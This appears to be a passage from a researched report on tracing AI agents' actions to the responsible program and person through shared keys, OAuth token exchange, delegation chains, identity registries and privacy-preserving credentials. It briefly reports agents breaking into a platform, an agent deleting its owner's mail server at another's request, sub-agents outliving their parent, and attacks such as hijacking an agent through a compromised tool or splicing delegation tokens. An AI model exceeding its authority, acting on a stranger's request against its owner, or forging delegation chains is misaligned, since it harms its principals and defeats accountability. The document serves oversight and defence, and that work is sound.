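# Attributing actions to the right agent when AI acts through intermediary accounts

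## The problem of finding who acted behind an account

Attribution means establishing who or what was behind an action. AI agents make this harder because they act through intermediary accounts (keys, shared logins, companies and payment addresses), so the record often names the account instead of whoever made the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Standards bodies are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft plan for a project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), only in February 2026.

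Even an ordinary purchase can make it hard to find who acted behind an account. Suppose the office manager of a café chain asks the firm's AI purchasing agent for 2,000 paper cups, and a week later 20,000 arrive. An outside IT contractor set up and runs the agent. The agent started a sub-agent to compare suppliers and pay. The sub-agent paid the cheapest supplier from the company's digital wallet, using an API key that the payroll software and two other agents also use.

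At least five records of this purchase exist, held by different parties.

| Record | Name on it | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's order book | The café chain | The manager, both agents, the contractor |
| Wallet provider's log | The shared API key | The program that presented the key, and whoever asked it to |
| Blockchain ledger | Two addresses, one paying and one receiving | Every person, company and program |
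| Log of the vendor hosting the AI model | The contractor's account | The payment itself, and perhaps the manager |
| Contractor's log of agent activity | The sub-agent | The purchasing agent that gave it the task, and the manager |

None of the five is false. The last row follows an example in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), where a log records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that handed over the task.

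Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the difficulty comes from evidence being scattered across organisations, not from agents being inherently more anonymous than people. The affected business sees only the action and the model vendor sees only the account, so someone has to connect the two. This happened only belatedly after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases, but they worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can piece together records from several organisations.

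### The people and programs involved

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps with tools or accounts. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from other AI software because they work in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. That is why the manager could ask for cups without naming a supplier. One design can run as many copies at once, and Reid and colleagues count each running copy as a separate agent. So "purchasing agent" in a log may identify only the design, and not the copy that placed the order.

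A sub-agent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts or instructs to do part of a task. Some systems create sub-agents without a person asking. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that operators cannot always see this happening.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Here, that is the café chain and, within it, the manager who gave the instruction. The operator configures and runs the agent, and may be someone else, such as the contractor. An overseer is anyone who must establish who acted. This could be the chain's auditor, a regulator, the wallet provider or a private investigator.

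"Principal" has another meaning in computer security. In Google Cloud's documentation, a principal is any identity that can receive access to a resource, including an account with no human user. An overseer who finds a "principal" in a system log may therefore have found only a machine account.

### What the names on a record stand for

An API is an interface through which one program requests a service from another, and an API key is a string of characters sent with the request. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and usage limits but does not identify the caller. Anyone who has the key can use it from anywhere unless the owner restricts it. The owner can limit it to certain servers or apps, which narrows down where a request came from but doesn't distinguish two programs on the same server.

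A service account is an account for software, not for a human user. It gives an overseer slightly more information than a bare key does, because it has its own permissions and someone created it for a purpose. But several programs can run under one service account. When three agents share one, their actions look the same in the logs, according to an article on delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

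An access token is a temporary pass that a program gets by proving its identity, and it allows a limited set of actions. Google Cloud compares it to a hotel key, which a guest gets by presenting documents at the desk and which opens only one room and the guest lift. If the key is lost, it still opens the room for whoever finds it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo likewise write in NIST's *Back to the Future* that API keys and bearer tokens (tokens that work for whoever presents them) do not prove identity.

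A digital signature is a mark that a program computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the document has changed. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly that text, but not that the text is true. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation which signs its activity records commits itself to their accuracy without proving that the actions happened.

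A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together and that anyone can usually read. An address on it works like an account number. On most public blockchains, a person or program can create an address without giving a name, and whoever has its secret key can spend from it. If the key belongs to a company, the overseer may still have to find the human who owns the company.

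### Causal attribution and principal attribution

Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution. Causal attribution means finding the agent or person whose decision produced an outcome. Principal attribution means finding the person or organisation that authorised the agent that acted. An overseer can succeed at either one and fail at the other, and the cups example can be varied to show both failures.

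Suppose the contractor kept a full log of what the agents did, including the supplier's order form, which counts in packs of ten, and the step at which the sub-agent entered 2,000. The log is enough to establish the cause. But six branch managers use the same purchasing agent, each with a separate budget, and the log doesn't record which of them set a task, so nobody can tell which manager asked for the order that the chain paid for. Reid and colleagues list three ways this failure can arise. One, as here, is that an agent serves several people without a record for each task. The others are credentials that several principals share, and identity systems that don't link an agent to an accountable owner. They regard all three as gaps that mature standards can already close, at least where one organisation governs every agent.

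Suppose only one manager uses the agent, and her signed request for 2,000 cups is on file. An investigator can identify her as the principal in a minute. But the contractor did not keep the message in which the purchasing agent handed the job over, so the investigator cannot tell what went wrong with the purchase. The number may have changed in that message, when the sub-agent read the order form, or somewhere in the supplier's software.

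Fuller logs would probably solve that. They would help less if the manager had asked for "enough cups for the summer", the purchasing agent had added a margin for hot weather, and the sub-agent had rounded up to reach a bulk discount. Each step is defensible, and no single one is the mistake. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and hold that such an outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem in payment approval, where planning, retrieval and execution agents each take a small part of the decision and nobody can say which component or design choice produced the error.

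Reid and colleagues define a failure of principal attribution as one that arises after somebody has identified the agent at fault. That order is natural for an internal inquiry. But when the manager's signed request is on file, the overseer knows who the principal is before knowing whether any agent was at fault. The overseer may then be tempted to treat the manager as the culprit because the name was so easy to find.

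### Four questions an overseer may be asking

"Who did this?" can mean any of four things.

1. Whose credential did the request carry?
2. Which program acted?
3. Who authorised it to act?
4. Who made the decision?

The wallet provider can tell at once that the credential belongs to the café chain. That doesn't identify the program that acted, because four programs use the key, and a thief might have it too. Fisher and Galluzzo observe in the NIST post that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and any person or service that obtains one can use it.

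Knowing which program acted does not establish on whose authority it acted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. An overseer who traced the agent to its owner and stopped there would have held a victim responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical commercial example in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity.

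Good security practice can make it harder to trace who started an action. In a chain that O'Reilly's article describes, a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make the transfer. The banking agent only has to check that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. This keeps banking powers away from programs that don't need them, but unless the request also carries proof of the earlier step, the banking agent's own record won't show who asked the bookkeeper for the payment.

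Authority also changes over time. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then notices the mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new one. The purchase was within the agent's authority when negotiations began, but not when the agent committed to it. An overseer who has only the original grant will wrongly conclude that the company authorised the purchase.

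Even a clear authorisation may not identify who made a decision. The manager authorised a purchase of cups, but she did not choose the supplier or, in the version with the order form, the quantity of 20,000. Requiring human approval does not fully solve this. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for permission too often, so the record can name an approver who never considered the decision. O'Reilly's article describes such an action as "traceable to a system but not to a decision".

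Principal attribution identifies who authorised an action, and causal attribution mostly concerns the decision to take it. Credentials and program identities are evidence for both. Tools for establishing permission are more developed than tools for establishing cause. Nian and colleagues note that recent work on delegation addresses who may act, while tracing an outcome back through several agents to whoever caused it remains largely an open problem.

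### Why the answer matters

Which question is worth the effort depends on what the overseer needs to do next. The most urgent use of attribution is stopping an agent, which often requires identifying only the credential or the program. Chocron and colleagues point out that a model vendor that can find the responsible deployment can warn its operator, or slow, suspend or shut off the deployment. When attribution is weak, stopping the agent can disrupt other work. If the café chain knows only that the order came through the shared key, it can cancel the key, but that also stops payroll. Shutting down the purchasing agent might not be enough either, because Reid and colleagues describe how sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has gone.

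Repairing the harm requires a principal, because the supplier has already shipped the cups and the chain cannot undo the sale without someone who has authority to negotiate a return. Assigning liability also requires a principal, and perhaps a cause, since the chain may want the contractor or the supplier to bear the loss. Discussing the mail server case, *Agents of Chaos* asks whether responsibility lay with the agent that carried out the request, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to the machine, or the provider that trained the model, but leaves the question unresolved. Reid and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to assign accountability to named roles in advance so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. For example, the café chain and its contractor could agree now on who pays for wrong orders, even if they never learn why this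 order was for tens of thousands of cups.

That would pay the bill without fixing the fault. Of all the uses of attribution, learning from a failure depends most on identifying the cause. The stakes rise with the number of copies, because every agent that runs a flawed design shares the flaw. If the sub-agent misread the order form, every copy may misread the next one. But if the purchasing agent garbled the number when it passed the job on, replacing the sub-agent named in the log won't fix the error.

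Most of the work of attribution has to happen before anything goes wrong: choosing which agents get an identity, issuing credentials that name both the person and the agent, keeping records that an outsider can check, and recording whether a person or a program made the decision. After an incident, the remaining work is to trace payment addresses, company owners and unknown agents, then find the decision that caused the outcome and establish who is legally responsible for it.

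## Choosing which agents get an identity and what it reveals

An identity for an AI agent is a name that other parties can check, usually because a secret key or a trusted issuer backs it. Before issuing identities, an operator has to decide what each name refers to and how much it reveals to the services the agent deals with. Both decisions limit what an investigator can find out later.

### What the name refers to

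Suppose three businesses have each built a product on the same AI model: a purchasing agent, a bookkeeping agent and a travel agent. Each product is running 40 sessions, where a session is one conversation or task, and the main agent in each session has started five sub-agents. The 120 sessions therefore have 120 main agents and 600 sub-agents, for a total of 720 agents.

| What each name refers to | Names needed | Running agents behind each name | What an investigator can tell apart |
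|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 720 | This model from other models |
| The deployed product | 3 | 240 | One business's product from another's |
| The session | 120 | 6 | One task from another, but not the agents within a task |
| Each main agent and sub-agent | 720 | 1 | Every agent that ran |

The table leaves out running instances (individual copies of a running program) because their number depends on how the software works. If each session gets its own copy, naming the copies is the same as naming the sessions. If one copy serves 20 sessions, each product needs only two copies, and an investigator who knows a copy's name still has 20 tasks to choose from.

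A session usually has one person behind it, so its name is the best lead for principal attribution, even though a sub-agent's name is more specific. The sub-agent's name helps more with causal attribution. If nothing links it to a session, though, the investigator can identify the program but not the manager who set the task. More specific names also make it easier to stop a faulty agent. If only products have names, blocking one sub-agent also blocks 239 other agents.

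Many records identify the product but not the individual agent. Most screens that ask someone to let an app read their calendar use OAuth, a standard that has each program register under a "client identifier". As McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a draft standard from July, an agent platform registers once and then runs many agents under that identifier. The service receiving their requests can therefore identify only the platform.

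Two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, discussed this problem at a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026. One group maintains OAuth, and the other works on identities for running software. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the discussion centered on whether a client identifier names a piece of software or one particular instance of it, a distinction that people working on OAuth have not always made. Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, uses the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent to ask what a service needs to know when it deals with the sub-agent.

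McGuinness would give every instance its own identifier. An "attester", usually the platform, vouches for each agent and issues the identifier. The identifier stays the same for as long as the instance runs, even if the instance's key changes, and the attester must never give it to another instance. A sub-agent that needs its own access has to present its own evidence, and the resulting record also identifies the agent that started it. A compromised agent therefore can't hide its identity by acting through sub-agents it starts. But a sub-agent that uses its parent's access gets no identifier of its own.

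The scheme depends heavily on the attester. McGuinness warns that an attester could issue one identifier to a pool of agents, and that the server receiving it would have no direct way to detect this. An overseer might notice later if the identifier appears in many unrelated tasks at once. When a platform vouches for its own agents, its claim about which model they use is also self-reported. Evidence from secure hardware or an independent attester would be stronger. The attester also decides what counts as an agent rather than an ordinary script, because McGuinness offers no test for this.

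None of this is settled. The July draft is one person's proposal, and it relies on a companion draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), that its author has since replaced. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth group discusses many proposals it has not accepted as standards.

### Names without a central issuer

Some researchers have tried to do without a central issuer by using decentralised identifiers. A program creates this kind of identifier from its own public key and proves ownership by signing with the matching secret key. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that this suits agents because a single registrar couldn't keep up with how quickly people copy and retire them across many platforms that don't trust one another.

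The drawback is that anyone can create as many of these identifiers as they like, and Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can do so. A decentralised identifier by itself therefore shows only that the same key signed on two occasions. Other evidence has to connect the key to a program or a person.

Earlier proposals differ in what evidence they add to an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and others, 2024) was among the first papers to suggest identifiers for AI systems. The LOKA protocol adds reputation scores and settles disputes by vote. Huang and colleagues add a directory of agents and outside issuers who vouch for what each agent can do. SPIFFE, an industry standard that predates most AI agents, identifies the machine or container where software is running, but not the model inside it. Ramil and colleagues object that under LOKA or Huang's scheme, an operator could register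 an agent properly, build a good reputation, and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

Their own scheme adds a fingerprint of the model, a check on the agent's behaviour over time, and a signed link to a responsible human. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the behaviour check detects a swapped model. That would help an overseer who suspects tampering, but it would do little to distinguish the 720 agents in the example, because they all run the same model. The investigator still needs separate keys or session names to tell those agents apart.

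Standards groups have mostly preferred to extend existing tools. A February draft (IETF, 2026) treats an agent as one more piece of running software that needs its own identifier, and reuses SPIFFE and OAuth. When the OAuth group discussed decentralised identifiers for a credential format in July 2025, several participants opposed them, and one thought they would make the specification "more complex and confusing" (IETF, 2025). Interest continues at the World Wide Web Consortium. *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (W3C, 2026) records that a community group watched a demonstration of a proposed standard for agent identity and delegation, and banned bots from its mailing list at the same meeting.

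### When two runs are the same agent

All these schemes need someone to decide where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents involved has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody claims the agent named in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist. The 17 copies could count as one agent, as 17, or as parts of a larger one.

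Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human principal, much as a bank's identity checks connect a payment to a customer. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs thick identity as well because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do, so punishing a careful owner would prevent very little.

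One argument about how to draw the boundaries between agents uses a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this will never deter her, and the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is happy so long as either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law should treat them as a unit. On this view, the correct count depends on the twins' goals. This is a serious obstacle for AI agents, because researchers can't reliably read goals from a model's internals, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different things.

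Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. When someone founds an A-corp, an AI manager receives its secret key, and any program with that key can act for the company. The manager can also issue narrower passes, which might let one agent inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and keys, so a bank could check a pass in a fraction of a second. Whatever an agent did with a valid pass would count as the company's own act.

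This spares people outside the company from deciding when two runs are the same agent. A supplier with an unpaid bill needs to know which A-corp placed the order, but not how many agents were involved. An investigator looking for the cause still has to decide which runs inside the company are the same agent, and the passes separate agents only as finely as the manager chose to issue them. If five sub-agents share one pass, or two copies of the manager hold the same key, the record merges their actions, as it did with the café chain's shared API key.

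The A-corp's claim to provide thick identity depends on a prediction about how managers will share control. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so Arbel and colleagues expect a manager to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. They expect A-corps that choose badly to waste their assets and fail, leaving survivors that each behave like a single agent. Something similar happens among ordinary firms, but a firm can do a great deal of damage before it fails. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a critique of the proposal, likewise argues that market selection penalizes harm afterwards instead of preventing it. It adds that an agent's way of pursuing goals can change within a single task, so a penalty designed for a stable agent may not work. Even so, it recommends that legislators adopt the registry separately. The registry looks like the stronger half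 of the proposal, because tracing an action to a company doesn't require that company to have coherent goals.

To stop human principals from hiding behind an A-corp, Arbel and colleagues would require founders to disclose the owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally risk only their stake, but courts could hold them liable for more if, for example, they had used the company for fraud. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some agents would lie about their affiliation and some businesses would prefer not to ask. They want the law to make agents present credentials and make businesses check them. Their post *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, June 2026) criticises an Argentine bill on companies run by AI. The bill makes such a company pay for harm its agents cause,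 but it doesn't provide for registries, keys or ownership disclosure, so a victim may be unable to tell which company is responsible.

People could still hide in two ways. The declared owner could be a front for someone else, which is an old problem with companies. The owner also may not be the person who gave the instruction. If the café chain's founder owned an A-corp that bought the chain's cups, an investigator would find the founder in the registry but not the manager who asked for the cups.

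### A named owner for each agent

An organisation can get part of the benefit without any new law by keeping its own ownership register, which names one accountable person for each agent. In the earlier example, the register would probably have one entry for each product, not 720. Sessions and sub-agents would have the same owner as their product. Each entry needs the agent's identifier, its operator, the owner's name and the dates the owner's responsibility began and ended.

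The dates matter most when the owner leaves. If the café chain's head of purchasing resigns in May and a successor takes over the agent, an investigator looking into a March order needs the previous owner's name. An overwritten entry would name someone who had not yet started the job. Arbel and colleagues' rule for selling an A-corp, that a transfer doesn't count until it is on the register, would work here too. The departing owner's manager could hold the entry until a successor accepts it. If nobody does, the safest course is to suspend the agent's access.

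Team agents need a different arrangement. For the purchasing agent, it would be better to make the head of purchasing the owner and to record which branch manager set the task in each session. The owner answers for how the agent is set up and whether it should keep running, but may know nothing about a particular order. Listing all six managers as owners would not show an investigator which of them set the task.

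A register entry proves, at most, that someone accepted responsibility for an agent during a certain period. It doesn't prove that this person configured the agent or asked it to do anything. Errors in the register are fairly easy to find, because an overseer can compare it with the staff list to identify owners who have left, and with activity logs to identify agents that nobody registered.

### How much the name reveals

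The organisation that runs an agent can know exactly who is behind it without telling every service the agent visits. Flanagan points out that a service may need to know different things depending on its purpose, and sometimes doesn't need to identify the agent at all. It can check that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted that authority. The cup supplier, for instance, mainly needs to know that the order is within the agent's spending limit and that someone will pay.

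An agent could show a service any of the following.

| What the agent shows | What the service learns | What an investigator can recover | Whether services can link its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal name | Who the principal is | The principal, from the service's own records, if someone verified the name | Yes, by comparing names |
| A stable pseudonym | That the same party has come back, and what it did before | The principal, if someone kept a record connecting the two names | Yes, unless each service gets a different pseudonym |
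| Proof of one attribute | One fact, such as a spending limit | The issuer of the proof, and the principal if the issuer kept records | Not from a common fact alone, but a reused key or signature would link it |
| A reference to an identity in escrow | That a third party holds the principal's name | The principal, after a lawful request to that third party | Yes, if every service sees the same reference |

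A legal name is simplest for the investigator, but it identifies the principal to every service, including those that only need to know whether the bill will be paid. A stable pseudonym lets a service refuse an agent that caused trouble before without knowing whose it is. Over months, though, the pseudonym's history may reveal the principal.

Proving a single attribute relies on selective disclosure, which lets someone show one fact from a signed credential and withhold the rest. The technique is part of the work of an IETF group that Flanagan co-chairs and describes in *SPICE* (2026). It protects privacy well but can leave an investigator with almost no identifying information. An attribute such as "may spend up to $500" could be true of thousands of agents, so tracing one of them depends on whether the issuer kept a record of that particular proof.

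Escrow is meant to protect the principal's privacy while still letting an investigator obtain the name. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a credit card. A shop checks that the card is valid, and the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. An A-corp's credential would work similarly, so a business dealing with the agent would not normally see the human principal. The rest of their plan could weaken this privacy. If the registry of owners is public, anyone who sees the A-corp's number can look up the owner without a court order. Services could also link the company's activity, even if the owners' names were sealed, because its number is the same everywhere.

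Escrow also has practical weaknesses. Whoever holds the names becomes a target for thieves and for governments that define lawful requests broadly. A holder in another country may answer an investigator slowly or refuse. Sometimes the name in escrow will turn out to be false because nobody checked it at the start.

### Flanagan's objection and the best reply

Flanagan worries most that identifying agents will also identify their users. Web tracking already shows which sites a person visited, but an agent's requests may also show what the person was trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. In one of her examples, someone asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single service needs all of these details, but if services can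 match the agent's identifiers, one of them or a data broker could combine the details.

The best reply is that the name a service sees can differ from the name an investigator can later recover. McGuinness's draft partly provides for this by recommending that an instance's identifier last only as long as its task or session, and not become a lasting pseudonym for the user across parts of life they would want to keep separate. Combined with escrow, this would let a platform use a new identifier for each task and keep a private record of whose task it was. Flanagan herself considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and such a record would preserve the evidence needed to establish it.

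This answers much of the objection, but Flanagan's flight example shows where it falls short. The medical condition, the price and the interview all belong to one task, so an identifier that lasts for the whole task would still let an airline and a clinic discover that they had dealt with the same agent. Giving each service a different identifier would prevent this, but the platform would have to do more work to be able to reconnect the identifiers during an investigation. The platform would also hold the complete picture that Flanagan doesn't want anyone to have. If it deletes the connecting record when the task ends, the user's privacy is much safer, but an investigator who arrives a month later has nothing to request. An operator therefore has to set a retention period, and a sensible starting point is the time a customer or supplier has to dispute a transaction.

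Changing identifiers also doesn't limit what the agent tells each service while it works. If the agent tells an airline "must not appear on my employer's travel account, interview at 3 p.m.," the airline learns that the user is hiding an interview from their employer, whatever name the agent used.

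## Issuing credentials that name both the person and the agent

An identity lets a service recognise an agent but doesn't show whose authority the agent is using. The credential the agent presents with each request has to show that. The most useful credentials name the person who granted the authority, the agent now using it and any agents in between. A company can already issue such credentials inside its own systems under a standard from 2020, but the proposals for work that passes between agents at several companies are still drafts and prototypes.

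### How an agent loses its link to a person

The three failures of principal attribution that Reid and colleagues identified all begin with how an operator issues credentials.

Shared credentials, such as the café chain's API key, are the simplest case. Only the company can fix this, by giving each program its own key. It can find other shared keys by working out which programs would stop if it cancelled each one. If unrelated programs would stop, the company can't tell from the key which of them acted.

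An agent with its own key can still leave unclear whom it acted for if it serves several people and doesn't keep a record for each task. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, describes an agent that has permission from both Alice and Carol to update the same dataset. If the agent makes Carol's update but files it under Alice's permission, the record names only Alice, and every check passes because her permission also covers the change. The mistake would be easier to spot if Alice's permission didn't cover the dataset. Dalugoda wants applications to tie each action to the task that triggered it. If an application can't tell which task that was, it should record the principal as unknown rather than pick a permission that fits.

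The third failure is an agent that can't be traced to a person. A contractor's test agent might keep a valid key for months after the project ends. Every log would identify the agent correctly, but no record would connect it to a person. An ownership register helps, but a credential system can go further and refuse access to any agent that can't show a person's grant. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) hold that agents should have identities distinct from their users' and should work only under a delegation from a user.

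### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose Alice is one of the café company's six managers. She asks a planning agent to restock her café. The planning agent starts a buying sub-agent, which orders $46 worth of cups. The sub-agent could log in with Alice's password, or with a token that carries only her name. This is impersonation, and the supplier's log would contain a line like this:

```
11:04  user=alice  order=cups  amount=$46
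```

With delegation, the sub-agent acts under its own identity, and its credential also names Alice:

```
11:04  user=alice  actor=buying-agent  earlier=planning-agent  order=cups  amount=$46
```

Both lines identify Alice as the principal, but only the longer one identifies a program for an investigator to examine. If the order was wrong, Alice can use that line to show that a program placed it. Under impersonation she can't show this, and if she placed the order herself and blames the agent, the company can't prove it.

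*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers both arrangements. It describes an impersonator as "indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is the person. The server that issued the token may still have recorded which program asked for it, and the token may carry that program's client identifier. An investigator who finds only Alice's name in the supplier's log should therefore ask whoever runs the login system for its records of issued tokens. If the agent typed in her password instead, there may be no record of the agent.

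### How token exchange records a chain

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The person signs in to an authorization server and approves the access the program requested. The server then gives the program an access token, which the program presents to the service that holds the account.

That covers one person and one program. Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next step. For the cup order, the exchange could go as follows.

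1. Alice approves the planning agent's access. The agent sends the authorization server her token and one of its own, and gets back a token with Alice as the subject and the planning agent as the actor.
2. The planning agent starts the buying sub-agent and passes it that token.
3. The sub-agent sends the server two tokens. The *subject token* is the one it has just received, and represents the party it is working for. The *actor token* is its own, and shows which program is asking. The sub-agent also states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
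4. The server checks that both tokens are valid. If the subject token has a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for Alice, the server can check the sub-agent against it.
5. The server issues a new token for the supplier.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "cafe-authorization-server",
  "aud": "cup-supplier",
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "scope": "place_order",
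  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "buying-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four fields hold the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time (11:30 on 5 December 2026, in seconds since 1970) and the permitted action. The outer "sub" identifies the person. The outer "act" identifies the program using the token now, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the program that acted before. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested. If the sub-agent had sent no actor token in step 3, the server could not have recorded a delegation and would have issued an impersonation token with only Alice's name.

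Under the standard, the supplier must consider only the outer fields and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the order. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors in this history "informational only". So even if the supplier had banned the planning agent, the standard would not let it reject the order because of the nested name. An investigator can still use that name as a lead.

The delegation chain in a properly signed token is a lead that needs checking, because the delegation may never have happened. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness called chain splicing, reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised program in the middle of a chain can pair a subject token from one task with an actor token from another. For example, it could pair Alice's token from the cup order with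 the token of a travel agent that was working for Carol. The authorization server finds that both are valid and issues a token in which the travel agent acts for Alice. A "may_act" field that left out the travel agent would stop this, but the field is optional, and it wouldn't help if Alice also uses the travel agent for other jobs.

Two other features of the standard can mislead an overseer. The server's policy determines whether a token names the actor, so the absence of an "act" field doesn't prove that Alice acted in person. Exchanging a token also doesn't tie how long the new token stays valid to the old one. If Alice withdraws her approval at 11:10, the sub-agent's token may keep working until 11:30 unless the operator has built a separate way to cancel it. An order at 11:20 would then carry a valid token even though Alice had already withdrawn her approval.

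Several drafts are meant to make the chain more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over successive exchanges. The June draft defines six ways of doing this, some of which disclose the whole chain to the receiver and some only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write the "act" field across token types and to mark what type of entity each actor is. The token above has no such marking, so only the names suggest that Alice is a person and the other two are programs.

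### From one grant to many

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) was an early proposal for credentials that let a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has permission for the particular action. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a companion standard for signing in, so that existing websites could adopt it without starting again.

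Their credential would also describe the agent's limitations. In one example, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and gives it a patient file that includes a specialist's video. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

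South and colleagues require a cryptographic link between the grant of authority and the person's digital identity, but that identity can be just an email account. An overseer then learns which account granted the authority, but may still have to find out who controls it.

The framework starts with a person who authorises a specific agent. Much of the work in 2026 examines what happens when that agent passes some of its authority to another. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth handles this poorly, because each further step needs another nested token and a token's contents can't change once the server has issued it. They propose storing each grant in a live graph of users, agents and resources, and checking the graph at every request. A grant could then carry a condition such as "only inside the office network". This makes permissions more current but gives investigators more records to preserve.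 Someone investigating an order from 11:04 needs the graph as it stood then, which may differ from the current one.

Companies also want to accept agents from organisations they have never dealt with. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out ten requirements for this. The receiving company should be able to check a delegation chain without contacting the company where it began, and to verify that no agent along the way has changed the name of the person at the start. Reece finds that token exchange guarantees neither to an outside company.

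### Grants that can only narrow

Attenuation is the rule that an agent cannot pass on more authority than it holds. Suppose the café company lets Alice spend up to $500 on supplies. She gives the planning agent a limit of $200, and the planning agent gives the buying sub-agent a limit of $50. The $46 order is within all three limits. If the planning agent had tried to give the sub-agent a limit of $300, the grant would have been invalid, even though Alice could have spent that much.

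These limits also help with attribution. Suppose the supplier receives a $180 order from the sub-agent. The order is within the $500 limit Alice gave the planning agent, but it exceeds the limit the planning agent gave the sub-agent. An investigator who sees both limits can tell that the sub-agent lacked authority for the order, and can ask why the payment system accepted it. If only Alice's limit were on file, the order would look normal.

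Ordinary OAuth permissions can't easily express such a limit. A scope like "place_order" is a plain label, so Sweeney uses a more detailed format that can list particular operations, resources and constraints. Each grant must also be narrower than the one before, and in Sweeney's design a central server checks this at every step. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the receiving service makes this check using only the token. Sweeney's central server can withdraw a whole chain of grants at once, but it must be available for every new grant. Prakash's tokens need no such server, but there is no developed system for cancelling them, so the protocol relies mainly on their expiring within the hour.

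A limit on each grant doesn't necessarily limit total spending. Prakash states that the protocol's budgets cap each token separately, and that the receiving service does not add up what an agent has already spent. The planning agent could therefore give five buying sub-agents $50 each, for a total of $250, and every grant would pass the check because $50 is below the planning agent's own $200 limit. One sub-agent could also place ten separate $50 orders. Some other system has to keep the running total, because an overseer can't tell from valid tokens alone whether the agents stayed within Alice's budget.

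### Whose key signs each step

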